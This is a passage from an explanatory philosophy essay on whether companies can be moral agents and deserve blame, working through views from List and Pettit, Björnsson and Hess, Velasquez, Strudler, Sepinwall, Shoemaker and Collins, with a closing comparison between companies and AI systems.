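| 1 or 3 | Each manager accepts a different premise and no other: all premises pass, but the recall fails |
| 0 or 2 | Two managers accept everything and the third doubts only the danger: the recall passes, but "the fix works" fails |

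To stay consistent, the company has to give up one of the conditions. It could let the chief executive decide everything, which abandons equal weight. It could also give the premises priority, which treats some questions differently from others. Many companies do something close to this by having engineers decide questions about the danger, designers about the fix and accountants about the cost.

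List and Pettit conclude that a company that settles the premises before the conclusion can have a mind of its own. Its judgement about the recall still depends entirely on the managers' views, but no one could work it out from what each manager thinks about the recall. What the company has already accepted would be a better guide to its next move than what the managers want.

The paradox shows that a company can come to a judgement that none of its members shares, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The company's judgement stays separate from theirs only while they answer each question honestly. If the sales manager knows how the others will vote, she can stop the recall by pretending to doubt the danger, and her two colleagues have the same motive to cheat. And in a company where the chief executive decides, the company's view may simply be the chief executive's.

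Nobody could blame the company for the recall, but a small change to the example produces a bad decision. Suppose the managers must decide whether the heater is safe, which requires a safe connector, a safe cable and a safe thermostat. Each thinks a different part is dangerous, so every part passes by two votes to one, and the company certifies a heater that all three managers believe is unsafe. The company has reached a conclusion of its own, but there is still someone to blame, because each manager thinks the heater could hurt someone and can see from the votes that the other two think so as well. So even if the paradox gives a company its own mind, its managers may have no excuse.

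### Acme

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, make a case for corporate agents that doesn't depend on a voting paradox. They describe Acme, an invented manufacturer of industrial chemicals. Acme has positions, such as that new products are a good way to raise profit, and goals, such as being profitable and environmentally responsible. It adopts a plan to develop a new product line cleanly. If the clean version is ruinously expensive, Acme will probably weaken its environmental commitment. If customers love the clean version, Acme will advertise it and give the commitment a bigger role.

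Björnsson and Hess hold that Acme's positions, goals and plans play the same role that beliefs, desires and intentions play in a person. These states change in response to new information, fit together fairly well, and guide what Acme does. They belong to Acme, not to its staff. An employee may think the new line is a mistake, or may never have thought about it, and still order the right chemicals because that is her job. The board may even vote for a product that no director likes, since directors are supposed to judge what suits Acme's existing commitments.

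A company's aims can differ from those of its staff. A clerk may enforce a returns policy he thinks is mean, but it is still the shop's policy. Björnsson and Hess add that this difference is easy to miss when staff and company want the same thing. They claim that if functionalism is the right account of what rational agents need, then some companies qualify. They don't try to persuade determined sceptics, and they accept that some readers will see this conclusion as a reason to reject functionalism.

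### Velasquez: whose act is it?

Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act belongs to the agent it originates in. The agent must form the intention or plan, perhaps with help, and carry it out by moving a body the agent directly controls. The heater company's manager decided to close the file and closed it with his own hand. On this view, the company cannot do the same, because it has no mind to form a plan and no body to control directly. Whenever "the company" does something, a human being has decided to do something and done it.

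Collectivists answer that Velasquez's definition assumes that every agent acts the way humans do. A company acts only through people, but collectivists see no reason why an agent must have limbs of its own. Pettit uses the example of a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule struck the weak spot in the glass, but the water was so hot that another would have hit it if that one had missed. Pettit says that the molecule caused the crack at one level and the temperature at another. In the same way, a clerk archives the engineer's form, but the company's rule made it nearly certain that whoever had that job would archive it.

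The flask example is a good answer to the claim that the company contributes nothing once its people have acted. It doesn't show that the company is an agent, because the water's temperature has an effect without deciding anything. To show agency, collectivists need to establish that what works through the clerk is a belief or goal of the company, which Velasquez also denies.

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez argues that the intentions we attribute to companies are always "as if" intentions. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that we call a dry lawn thirsty without supposing that it wants a drink. Velasquez thinks that talk of a company's intentions either describes or prescribes. Roughly, "Acme wants to enter the Asian market" describes a pattern in what people at Acme do, whereas "our company puts safety first" on a poster is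 meant to guide what they do.

Björnsson and Hess can reply that they only call Acme's states "rationally equivalent" to beliefs and intentions. A human belief may involve more, but they think acting rationally doesn't require the rest. On this view, the lawn is a poor comparison because, unlike Acme, it can't give up one goal because it conflicts with another, or change a plan after reading a sales report. Velasquez would answer that people at Acme read the report. The two sides disagree most deeply about what an intention is. Velasquez thinks a real intention has to exist in a mind, while a functionalist thinks anything that functions as an intention is one. Both sides agree on the facts about companies, so those facts couldn't settle the question.

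Velasquez also accuses collectivists of a mistake related to the *fallacy of division*, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. Five police officers can surround a house, though none of them can do it alone. That doesn't mean a sixth thing is doing the surrounding. Likewise, the fact that no single manager recalled the company's heater doesn't show that some further agent did, because the managers recalled it together.

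This defeats any argument that infers a separate agent merely from the fact that no member did the act. The collectivists' better argument is that a company's commitments guide what its people do. Acme's commitment to clean production helps explain what its buyers will order, even after half of them have been replaced, whereas surrounding the house doesn't explain what the officers will do next week. Velasquez may still say that the new buyers read the old instructions, but the police officers no longer look like a close parallel.

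Velasquez's references include newspaper reports on a real hidden defect. National Semiconductor, a California chipmaker, pleaded guilty in 1984 after selling the US military chips it had not properly tested, with falsified records. The company accepted responsibility as a company but would not name the people involved. According to the headlines, two workers had tried to stop the cheating. Here the talk of corporate responsibility protected particular people, which is what Velasquez fears. A collectivist can share that fear, because nothing in collectivism gave the company a reason to keep the names secret.

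### Rönnegard: can a company choose?

The philosopher David Rönnegard credits Velasquez with showing that companies lack intentions and actions of the right kind, but thinks there is a simpler argument. To be a moral agent, a thing needs autonomy, meaning that it must be able to choose its own intentions. A company's intentions come from its members, so it can't have autonomous intentions or act autonomously, and therefore can't be responsible for anything separately from them.

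The recall vote helps show how strong this argument is. If the managers apply the premise rule mechanically, the company seems to choose no more than a pocket calculator does. If they override the rule when its result looks foolish, the choice seems to be theirs. Either way, it is hard to find a moment when the company itself could have chosen differently.

Collectivists reply that human choice would fail the same test. People don't choose the genes and upbringing that shaped them, and a surgeon who looked inside someone's head would find cells that fire without choosing to. If people are autonomous anyway, it is because they can examine and change their aims. Companies do this too. Acme can weaken its environmental commitment, and a board can use a company's rules to change those rules, which the cylinder robot can't do.

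Rönnegard can say that people made every one of these changes, whereas no person inside the woman's head made hers. The comparison with brain cells hides this real difference, since directors, unlike cells, have views about what the company ought to do and can refuse to go along with it. But the difference supports a narrower conclusion than Rönnegard's, that whenever a company could have chosen otherwise, some people in it could have too. A collectivist who blames both the company and its people can accept that.

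### Ludwig: do we need another agent?

According to Strudler's (2023) *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Kirk Ludwig objects that there is no theoretical reason to suppose that anything exists beyond the individual members. An individualist can explain the recall by listing what each manager believed about the danger, the fix and the cost, and adding that all three had agreed to act on whatever the premise votes implied. Similarly, two friends who let a coin decide where to eat may end up somewhere neither of them prefers, but this doesn't show that anything other than the two friends has a preference.

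List and Pettit would agree that a company is not an extra substance on top of its members. They say that the group's attitudes *supervene* on its members, a term Strudler explains with a tomato. The tomato's colour can't change unless its molecules do, yet it makes sense to talk about the colour. List and Pettit would defend talking about the company in a similar way. A retailer who has bought from Acme for ten years can predict what it will do about a faulty batch without knowing who works there, and a list of everyone's beliefs would be useless to her even if she could get one.

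This answers Ludwig if he means that talk of companies serves no purpose. But usefulness doesn't prove agency. Forecasters find it useful to say that a storm is heading for the coast, and a storm is real without being an agent. The comparison with a coin is weak because a coin keeps no record of earlier decisions and can't detect a contradiction between two of them. The more a company resembles Acme rather than a coin, the more justified it is to describe the company as an agent.

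### Strudler: which people are Volkswagen?

Alan Strudler once wrote, with William Laufer, that the acts of senior managers can simply be the acts of the company, but he has since renounced that view. In 2023 he offered an argument that avoids the philosophy of mind. He allows that some groups may be agents, with beliefs and intentions, and asks which people could make up the agent that is supposed to be the company. His main example is Volkswagen, whose engineers, at managers' direction, fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and made the cars look cleaner than they were.

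Strudler compares a large company to a ship that three pirates have seized, enslaving the crew. While the crew scrub the deck, the pirates agree to turn south, and one of them turns the wheel. The three may form a group agent, but the crew aren't part of it, because they didn't join in the decision, authorise it or know about it. Most Volkswagen employees, he argues, were in a similar position. They fitted windscreens and served lunches for pay, and the people behind the fraud hid it from them.

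A collectivist could reply that the agent is made up of the managers alone. Strudler thinks this makes the company redundant, because blaming Volkswagen would add nothing to blaming its management. So collectivists have to include ordinary employees, and he argues that no collectivist has explained what ties those employees to the company's acts.

Pettit's answer is that members commit themselves, openly or by implication, to stand behind what the company's spokespersons say. Strudler replies that a commitment is something like a promise, and that employees make no such promise and have no reason to. A Volkswagen electrician agrees to wire what her supervisor tells her to, but not to back the company's choice of tyres, let alone a crime. An employee who knows that her company does wrong may stay because she needs the wages, and may protest against it at weekends.

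Strudler argues against French by inventing an organisation made up of himself, the reader and Boris Johnson. Strudler draws up an organisation chart, writes a policy that lets him commit crimes, and sprays graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. The chart and policy are in place, but the three of them plainly didn't do it together. French might answer that the sham organisation lacks employees, so Strudler gives a second example. Gustav trims trees at Volkswagen, which dismisses him and then hires his new firm to trim the same trees under the same direction. It seems arbitrary that the trimming should stop being an act of Volkswagen on the day his contract changes.

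The philosopher Michael Bratman proposes another tie between a company's members. In his account, a *kernel* of people at the top share a policy of following the organisation's rules, and everyone else, in the *penumbra*, follows those rules for reasons the kernel supplies, such as pay. Strudler points out that Gustav the contractor also follows Volkswagen's rules to get paid. Adding that members cooperate with the rules doesn't help much, because a worker who fits seats may have no more to do with the finance department than Gustav has. Strudler thinks Bratman's theory picks out managers and the people they recruit, and perhaps several such groups in one company, but never the company as a whole.

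Björnsson and Hess had already described a tie weaker than a promise, in which an employee lets the company's commitments shape what she does at work, whatever she thinks of them. The windscreen fitter does this, and it is why the cars get built. Her work is then part of how Volkswagen acts, but she need not support everything Volkswagen does. Björnsson and Hess also leave open whether a company is a group of people. If it is an organised system that includes people, contracts and records, asking which people *are* Volkswagen may be like asking which cells are the electrician. Stephanie Collins has since defended a view of this general kind in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), treating an organisation as a material thing that has its members as parts.

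Gustav's case shows that the company has no sharp boundary, but many real things lack one, such as a cloud, where nobody can say exactly which droplets belong to it. Collectivism doesn't require that blaming the company means blaming everyone in it. If it did, his case would matter more, because we would need to know whether he was a member.

The argument from redundancy has a gap as well. An agent made up only of managers need not be the same as the managers taken one by one, as the vote on the recall showed. Strudler grants for the sake of argument that a group agent can differ from its members in this way, so blaming the management group might add something. He could answer that the group is still not Volkswagen, and his argument seems strongest here. The agent that deserves the blame, if there is one, may be much smaller than the company that a court fines, which is one reason he wants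 prosecutors to stop charging companies. He is also writing only about large publicly traded companies. In a heater company with a dozen staff who discuss everything over lunch, nearly everyone might belong to the group that decides.

### A defect that nobody chose to hide

The toaster rule divides these views more sharply than an ordinary cover-up does, because no human being decided to keep the fire from anyone.

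For Velasquez, each act belongs to the person who performed it. The clerk meant to file a form, and the author of the rule meant to sort toaster failures. Since nobody meant to hide a danger, nobody hid one, and the company can't have meant to either. At most, the people who kept an old rule for a new product were careless. Salviato takes a middle position, accepting that a company can be directly responsible for unintended outcomes and for what its policies lead people to do. But he argues that the blame belongs to individuals, because the company lacks autonomy.

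By French's account, the company is less culpable than a collectivist might expect. Filing the report was an intentional act of the company, since the clerk followed company procedure. But the company intended to file an irrelevant test result. It did not intend to hide a fire risk, just as Hamlet did not intend to kill Polonius. French later added a principle of *responsive adjustment*, on which an agent who learns that it has done harm and fails to change its ways can become answerable for the original harm too. This principle applies if the company discovers the report after the tenant's death and leaves the toaster rule in force. But by then somebody has read the report, and people are to blame as well.

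Functionalists face a harder question about what the company knew. On their account, a belief is a state that guides action, and the report in the archive didn't affect the design, the advertising or the lawyer's settlements. The company acted on the assumption that the heater was safe. By this test, then, the company did not know what was in the report, and it mistakenly believed the heater was safe.

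So a collectivist should probably accuse the company of carelessness in this case, not concealment. List's condition requires only reasonable access to the relevant information, and the company had that because the drawer was unlocked. How serious the carelessness was depends on why nobody looked. If the company had rewritten its forms for the heater and still left no box for danger, that would suggest that customers' safety counted for little among its goals. But the rule was left over from toasters, which suggests something closer to forgetfulness.

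Some recent work would have us stop asking who is to blame in such cases. In an abstract on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Pettit's 2007 article, Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks, writing about artificial agents, call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They propose looking instead for *control gaps*, where the causal control an agent exercises does not match the moral control it ought to have or imitate. The idea can also be applied to the heater company, whose filing rule controlled whether news of a fire reached anyone who could stop the sale, and did not respond to danger. This is probably the most useful description for whoever has to redesign the form, but it leaves open whether anyone wronged the tenant's family.

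The collectivist has a better complaint about the letter to retailers. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that companies are fit to be held responsible because they are *conversable*, meaning that other people can ask them questions and rely on the answers. A spokesperson's statement commits the company, and the company fails as an agent if it doesn't live up to that commitment. The heater company told shops that its heater was safe without checking its own test records. In the version of the story where the chief executive who signed the letter dies and a successor takes over a week before the fire, the shops were still relying on the letter, and they would have said that they were relying on the company.

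An individualist can explain this without a corporate agent. The dead man gave the assurance carelessly, and the law makes the company stand by it, as it makes an estate pay a dead person's debts. This covers what the shops and the family can claim. A collectivist will object that this explanation leaves out the company's own carelessness in giving its word, and that an estate never gives its word.

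## Can a company be blamed if it cannot feel guilt?

Even if the collectivist is right and the heater company was itself careless when it gave retailers its word, Amy Sepinwall thinks it would make no sense to blame the company, because a company has no feelings. She is willing to suppose that a company is a moral agent with its own beliefs and intentions.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, a 2021 interview, sets out her argument in a few steps:

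1. We can blame only those who can experience guilt.
2. Only something with feelings can experience guilt.
3. A company has no feelings.
4. So it makes no sense to blame a company.

Most people will accept the third step, so the argument depends mainly on the first. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Unemotional Corporation*, Sepinwall suggests that a large part of the point of blaming people may be to make them feel bad. The person who takes the blame to heart has "the sinking feeling in her stomach, the internal cringe". If the dead tenant's sister writes a furious letter to the heater company, the clerk who opens it may feel dreadful despite having done nothing wrong, but the company won't feel anything.

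Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, describes a related argument by the philosopher Michael McKenna. It starts from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which explains responsibility through *reactive attitudes*, emotions such as resentment, indignation and guilt that people feel in response to good or ill will. McKenna sees showing resentment as a kind of conversation in which the resentful person demands goodwill from the other. He thinks only someone who can feel resentment can understand that demand and respond to it properly, and he is extremely sceptical that a company could take part in such a conversation.

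We can test the claim that blame requires a capacity for guilt by applying it to a person. Suppose the heater company's manager has never been able to feel guilt, and that he closed the file understanding exactly what might happen. If the claim is true, he deserves no blame. Some philosophers accept something like this. Shoemaker thinks that psychopaths can be cruel and deserve our disdain, but not our anger. Many people would find it hard to believe that the manager deserves no blame, since he knew as much about the danger as anyone and chose to hide it. If they are right, a company's inability to feel guilt isn't enough to excuse it either.

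Sepinwall doesn't want companies to get away with wrongdoing. A court may not punish an innocent person just to deter others, but she thinks a company lacks this protection because it is not a moral person, so a court may punish it if doing so would probably deter wrongdoing. Punishing a company also hurts shareholders and staff, who are moral persons, and she accepts that their suffering might be a reason not to prosecute. She would blame senior managers. Since the company is their project, the law could punish them indirectly by damaging it, for example by barring it from public contracts.

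On her view, a company that pleads that it can't feel guilt, and so can't deserve blame, would also have to give up a good deal of political influence. She argues that voters need empathy to judge how other people should live, and a company has none, so it should have at most an advisory role in a democracy. She favours stricter limits on campaign spending and lobbying.

### What guilt does

Björnsson and Hess accept that a company has no painful feelings, but they deny that this matters. As with beliefs and intentions, they ask what guilt does in a person, which of those functions a moral agent needs, and whether a company could have them.

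Someone who feels guilty believes that she did something bad through ill will or a lack of proper regard for others. She keeps thinking about it, and she is sad, or angry with herself. She is ready to apologise, to put up with harsh treatment, to compensate the people she harmed and to change her ways. At least some of this readiness is direct, meaning that it doesn't come from working out that these things will benefit her.

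Guilt keeps a person's attention on the harm she has done when other things compete for it, and it moves her to put things right even if nobody is threatening her. Björnsson and Hess take this from the philosopher Paul Russell, who compares people without moral emotions to people who can't feel fear. A fearless person can know that a cliff edge is dangerous, but the knowledge won't make him step back. Similarly, a company that only calculated the cost of fines would know that it had done wrong but do nothing about it until somebody threatened to sue.

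To show that a company need not be like that, Björnsson and Hess return to Acme, their invented chemicals manufacturer. A competitor, B-Corp, accuses Acme of polluting a river with its new production line. Acme investigates and finds that the line does use the chemicals, lacks some safety measures and has been using more solvent than it should. The board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts the long, expensive job of assessing the damage so that it can be cleaned up.

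None of this requires any employee to feel guilty. Each might privately think the accusation is mistaken and still carry out the new policy, as they did the old one. Many may also become a little more careful without deciding to, and if their colleagues tolerate or encourage this, it can become a habit that outlasts the scandal. Björnsson and Hess think Acme then has a *moral equivalent* of guilt, meaning everything about guilt that a moral agent must have. In a sequel, the consultant discovers that B-Corp polluted the river and tried to pin it on Acme. Acme withdraws its apologies and considers how to retaliate. Björnsson and Hess treat this as Acme's equivalent of indignation.

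Sepinwall could object that their account leaves out the pain of guilt. Björnsson and Hess answer that an agent who notices its wrongs and is moved to repair them is a proper target of indignation, whether or not it suffers. They add that a company in Acme's position undergoes something it wants to avoid, because its new values clash with its old habits and commitments. This addition isn't very convincing, because moving to a new warehouse also disrupts a company, and that would give victims no satisfaction. But their main answer doesn't depend on it.

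### Remorse or public relations?

Suppose the heater company's directors find the engineer's test report after the tenant's death. They apologise on television, recall every heater and pay the family. A good publicity adviser would have recommended all of this, so these actions alone don't show that the company feels guilt.

The philosopher Bill Wringe has suggested that a company is insincere when its actions don't match its words. Björnsson and Hess think this makes sincerity too easy, since a company could do everything it promised for the wrong reasons. They judge sincerity by what prompts the response. Acme's apology is non-strategic if Acme makes it because its settled position is that anyone responsible for harm should apologise and pay, even at a cost. Concern for its image may still affect the wording, and may even explain why Acme adopted that position years ago. They point out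 that people are similar, since our readiness to feel guilt may have developed partly because it was useful to us.

The best evidence of remorse comes from cases where remorse and concern for publicity would lead a company to do different things. The two households whose heaters burned first are still under a promise of silence. Releasing them would suggest remorse, since a company interested only in its image would hold them to it. Or suppose the engineers search the archive and find the same connector in a fan heater that the company stopped making years ago, and nobody outside has noticed. Writing to the owners would bring the company only more bad news, so if it writes to them, it is probably moved by something besides embarrassment. It would also help to know whether the company keeps its new safety office three years later, when the reporters have gone and somebody proposes closing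 it to save money.

These tests can mislead because a company may do the right thing out of self-interest. A far-sighted adviser might recommend disclosing the fan heater's defect in case a journalist found it later. Real cases are no easier to judge. GM's compensation fund disregarded drivers' own faults, which looks generous, but a generous offer can also keep a company out of court.

It is often hard to tell whether a person is sorry, too. Someone who has let down a friend can apologise convincingly while feeling only irritation. Most of us still think there is a fact about whether he is sorry, even if we never learn it. Shoemaker doubts that there is any such fact about a company.

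### What an angry person wants

Shoemaker lived in New Orleans when BP's oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. People there were furious but had trouble finding anything to be furious at. Many boycotted BP petrol stations. BP had sold the stations years before, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that owned them.

Shoemaker works out what angry people want from what makes them stop being angry. Suppose you promise to help a friend move house and don't turn up. You might admit your fault, apologise, pay for the removal van or promise never to do it again. In the psychological research he cites, each of these makes forgiveness more likely, but sincere remorse is by far the best predictor. He thinks the others matter mostly as signs of remorse. If your friend learned that you had faked it to get back into favour, she would probably take back her forgiveness.

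Shoemaker takes remorse to be more than a wish to repair the damage. It means seeing what you did from your friend's side, as though you were the one waiting on the pavement with the boxes, and being pained by it. He allows that a company could have an equivalent of guilt, since guilt is largely about making amends. But he argues that nothing in a company's policies could substitute for seeing the loss through the victim's eyes, because for him remorse is that way of seeing, whatever its effects.

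Björnsson challenged Shoemaker with a hypothetical case in which BP writes to everyone its spill harmed, brings in independent experts, admits that it didn't think enough about safety or wildlife, does all it reasonably can to repair the damage, and meets regularly to discuss what it might have done differently. In this case, BP does none of this for strategic reasons, and it is unclear what more anyone could ask for. Shoemaker replied that these are all decisions and actions, and that if he started to wonder whether BP was sincere, there would be nothing left to discover.

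There does seem to be something to discover about BP's motives. Minutes and emails could show whether it acted on a settled rule about making amends or on a forecast of its share price, and the difference would matter to anyone dealing with the company. They couldn't show whether BP *minded* what it had done. Shoemaker grants that angry people may really want sincerity, and that painful feelings may just be the human way of signalling it. The economist Robert Frank calls such emotions *commitment devices*, because they show that a person will stick to shared values even when this requires a sacrifice. A company could build a commitment device by setting up a response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong, whatever the effect on its profits, and that costs too much to pass for a business expense. The heater company could, for instance, give an outside trust the power to publish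 its fire reports and order a recall. Shoemaker thinks companies do nothing like this yet, but that perhaps we ought to make them.

In the meantime, he thinks companies are responsible in the sense of being *answerable*, since they can weigh reasons and explain their actions when asked, but not in the sense of being *accountable*, which takes a capacity for empathy. So we can disapprove of a company, protest against it and demand that it change, but it's a mistake to be angry with it as we would be with a person.

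Protest can be a serious form of blame. Shoemaker discusses an enslaved man who condemns his owner, who is merely amused. The man still stands up for himself, and his blame is entirely fitting. Some philosophers conclude that blame is basically protest, which would make companies easy to blame. Shoemaker disagrees, because the man's blame would achieve something more if the owner were shaken into seeing what he had done. That seems right, but the example also counts against Shoemaker, because the man's anger is as fitting as his protest even though it has little chance of getting through to the owner. Shoemaker would have to say that the anger is fitting because the owner, unlike a company, could in principle have understood it.

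If Shoemaker is right, the tenant's family can say that the company wronged them and insist that it change, but they can't get remorse from it. This may be why companies' apologies so often sound hollow. But it barely weakens the narrower collectivist claim that a company can be at fault in its own right.

### The robot problem

Stephanie Collins agrees with Sepinwall that blame requires something that can feel, but she thinks a company can feel. *I, Volkswagen* (Collins 2022) starts from a puzzle for functionalists. If a company has beliefs and goals only because of how its parts work together, then it is like a complicated robot, and we don't blame robots. According to Collins, this is because blame presupposes *moral self-awareness*, an awareness of one's own wrongdoing, which a robot has no capacity for. A company seems to lack that capacity too, but unlike a robot, it has people in it.

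Collins's solution, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, treats an organisation's members as its material parts. She argues that an organisation inherits some of the feelings its members have while performing their roles, just as a motorbike gets its colour from its parts. If the heater company's safety manager reads the test report and feels guilty, as safety manager, about what the company did, then the company literally feels guilty.

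Some properties pass from parts to wholes more easily than others. A motorbike is red if its tank and panels are red, but one red bolt doesn't make it red, and a child might be able to lift every part of a motorbike but not the whole thing. So it isn't obvious that one person's guilt could be enough, or that it would still be guilt once it belonged to the company. The restriction to people performing their roles sensibly excludes an accountant's guilt about her divorce. But Gioia's worries about recalls woke him at night, and it would be odd if they became Ford's only when he got to the office.

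Suppose nobody at the heater company feels any guilt. The manager is pleased with himself, and everyone else thinks the tenant was unlucky. The company still meets Collins's requirement, which is a *capacity* for moral self-awareness, because its staff are able to feel guilty as members of the company even though they don't. We can blame it, just as we blame shameless people.

Collins disagrees with Björnsson and Hess about how such a company could respond to what it has done. Suppose its board feels no guilt but follows a settled policy of recalling dangerous products and compensating the victims. Björnsson and Hess would say that the company has shown the equivalent of guilt. Collins would say that it could still deserve blame, but that recalling the heaters wouldn't mean it felt guilty. The tenant's sister would probably agree with Collins, while a family still using one of the heaters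 has more reason to care about the policy.

A company might also train its people not to feel guilt, as Gioia's job at Ford taught him to mute his emotions. If everyone at Ford had done the same, the company's capacity for moral self-awareness would arguably have been dormant rather than lost, since seeing one burned Pinto was enough to bring Gioia's feelings back. Ford's callousness would therefore not have freed it from blame.

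Philosophers who think groups can be blameworthy usually deny that groups have moral rights, on the ground that groups can't feel. Collins argues in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that the best case for blaming groups calls that denial into question, which some collectivists will dislike. If a company gets enough feeling from its staff to deserve blame, it may also get enough to have some claims on us. Björnsson and Hess say their own argument doesn't commit them to this, but they leave the defence of that claim for later.

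### Can a company answer a complaint?

In April 2017 United Airlines had a passenger, David Dao, forcibly removed from a plane, and he was seriously injured. The airline at first tried to blame Dao, which made people much angrier. In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm start from cases like this and ask how a company deals with the people it has wronged, rather than what goes on inside the company.

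They rely on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that moral demands are something one person addresses to another. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. John might stop because he thinks harassment is bad in general, because he fears she will report him, or because Jane has the standing to demand it. He recognises her authority only in the last case. Philosophers call this a *second-personal* account because the demand goes from an "I" to a "you".

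For a company to be a moral agent on this account, three things must be true:

- Other people can have reactive attitudes, such as resentment, towards the company itself.
- They can start a dialogue by expressing those attitudes to it.
- The company can acknowledge their authority. It has to give their complaints weight because of who is complaining, consider its conduct from their side, and then either justify itself or admit fault, make amends and change.

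Morrison and colleagues don't claim that any actual company meets these conditions. But they have to answer Sepinwall and Shoemaker, because none of the conditions explicitly mentions feeling. Against Sepinwall, they point out that the sting of blame may be only a useful effect. Strawson thought that resentment is appropriate when somebody has shown ill will, whether or not it is useful. If so, a company's immunity to the sting would be no reason not to resent it. They admit that Sepinwall's argument is strong if the sting is an essential part of blame.

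Against Shoemaker, they say that we can't be certain of a human being's sincerity either, so a credible signal is the best we can hope for from anyone. This is true, but it only answers a worry about evidence, and Shoemaker's point was that in the company's case there is no further fact for the signal to be evidence of. They also appeal to autistic people who, on their description, work out moral demands without the usual emotional responses and are plainly moral agents. The comparison shows at most that an agent can do without the usual feelings, not that it could do without any.

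Morrison and colleagues' account is more useful on how people can complain to a company. You can tell a person directly that he has wronged you, but a company needs what they call a *forum*, a place where it can receive complaints. Everyone must have access to at least one forum, personally or through a representative, and the company must have a procedure for considering the complaints made there. Paying someone to read social media comments doesn't count if that person doesn't have to pass them on to decision-makers.

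The heater company fails this test. Its lawyer answered the first two households' complaints, but nothing required her to tell anyone who could change the heater. The settlements then stopped those households from complaining elsewhere. The neighbour in the flat above might never have thought to write at all.

The account has an uncomfortable result, which Morrison and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary charity, ImpactCo, that runs good schools in poor countries. ImpactCo learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils. In its culture, the only thing that matters is protecting its ability to operate, so it covers up the abuse to avoid damaging publicity. Because that culture lets it consider the victims only as a threat to its mission, Morrison and colleagues conclude that it isn't a moral agent. They say the same of an organisation whose policies require it always to deny liability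 or to suppress uncomfortable information. On this account, a company with a strict policy of burying defects could not be blamed for doing so.

They reply that we can punish ImpactCo anyway, just as we train dogs with rebukes without thinking that dogs are morally responsible. The company's officers can't use it to escape responsibility either. This answers the worry that companies could escape punishment by making themselves deaf. But on this account, the abused children would be mistaken to say that ImpactCo wronged them.

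It is doubtful that ImpactCo lacks the capacity. It weighs justice for the children against its fundraising, so it seems to have noticed the children's claim and overridden it. Morrison and colleagues themselves allow that a company which justifies everything by profit may be able to recognise other people's authority but not do so, in which case it is acting immorally. Some organisations may lack the capacity, since Piovarchy observes that some groups seem unable to respond to certain kinds of consideration. If such an organisation once had the capacity, we can blame it for making itself unable to respond, as we blame a drunk driver who can't brake in time for getting drunk. If its founders built it without the capacity, they are to blame.

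### Companies and machines

Collins uses robots to show what functionalists leave out. Others take the comparison as a reason to treat companies and machines alike. Christian List argues that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives, so similar questions about responsibility and rights arise for both. Björnsson and Hess ask when machines that gather information, make decisions and learn from the results will become moral agents too. Several writers on robots argue that the law could hold robots responsible, since it already holds companies responsible although they aren't human.

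Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think this is a mistake. This is the same Velasquez who opposes blaming companies. They argue that a company consists of agents and can act only through them, and that neither is true of an AI system. They imagine a programmer who writes software that rejects mortgage applications on racist grounds. If he later sees that he was wrong, the software will keep rejecting applications on the same grounds. If everyone in a racist organisation came to see that they were wrong, they would start getting rid of its racist policies, and the organisation would change with them.

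The heater company under the old toaster rule falls between these two cases. Even if everyone there cared about customers' safety, the rule would keep sending fire reports to the archive until somebody noticed it. But people there could notice it, which no part of the mortgage software could do.

Punishing a company can also serve a purpose because there are people in it. A fine can make its managers behave better, and someone feels the loss, usually the shareholders. By contrast, Bhargava and Velasquez think that punishing a self-driving car that had killed someone, say by infecting it with a virus, would be about as productive as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

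They then argue that the same feature gives companies an excuse. Like Rönnegard, they think a company has no control over what its members put into it, and they compare it to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered to make him commit a crime. The company performed the act, but it would almost always have this excuse, which a machine that acted on its own would lack.

Comparing a company's members to a neuroscientist who controls someone's mind is unfair to collectivists. The neuroscientist interferes from outside and bypasses the victim's own thinking. On Björnsson and Hess's account, the members' work is how the company thinks, and the company's existing commitments shape what they contribute. Calling the members an outside force assumes that the company is separate from them, which conflicts with Velasquez's own view.

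Bhargava and Velasquez have a stronger argument when they say that collectivists move too quickly from "no member is to blame" to "the company is to blame". They imagine a Mafia boss who plans to murder a rival, but before he can, his toddler shoots the man dead with a gun the child thinks is a toy. The toddler isn't to blame, but the boss isn't guilty of this killing either, even though he wanted the man dead. Similarly, suppose the heater company's directors would happily have hidden the fire report, but a clerk archived it under the toaster rule before they heard of it. We could blame the company for its bad attitude, but that attitude played no part in hiding the report. To blame the company for the concealment, we would need to show that its own aims or carelessness kept the rule in place.

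Critics also complain that collectivists never say when a *company* has an excuse. If a foreign government's mole had caused BP's oil spill, and BP's policies had nothing to do with it, BP surely wouldn't be to blame. Collectivists can agree, because this follows from Collins's condition that the company must have made the difference.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkela give a different reason for not blaming robots. They argue that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would not be autonomous, because engineers would have given it those capacities. The argument could also apply to companies, since founders and lawyers design them. A company can rewrite the rules it started with, which may be enough to make it autonomous, but it needs people to do the rewriting. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* suggests that people and machines acting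 together might form a collective agent that could be morally responsible, even though the machines alone could not. A heater company that used software to sort its fire reports would be a hybrid of this kind.

Suppose the heater company replaces its clerk with software, then its lawyer, and eventually everyone. For Sepinwall, the company was never a fit target for blame, but now there would be no managers to blame in its place. For Björnsson and Hess, it could still deserve blame, so long as the system recognised its wrongs and was moved to put them right. Collins would have to say that the company stopped being blameworthy no later than when the last person who could feel guilty on its behalf left. On Bhargava and Velasquez's argument, the company would lose the excuse it always had, since nobody inside could force it to act, although they would still want to know whether such a system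 could be responsible for anything.

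## Do people blame a company as they blame a person?

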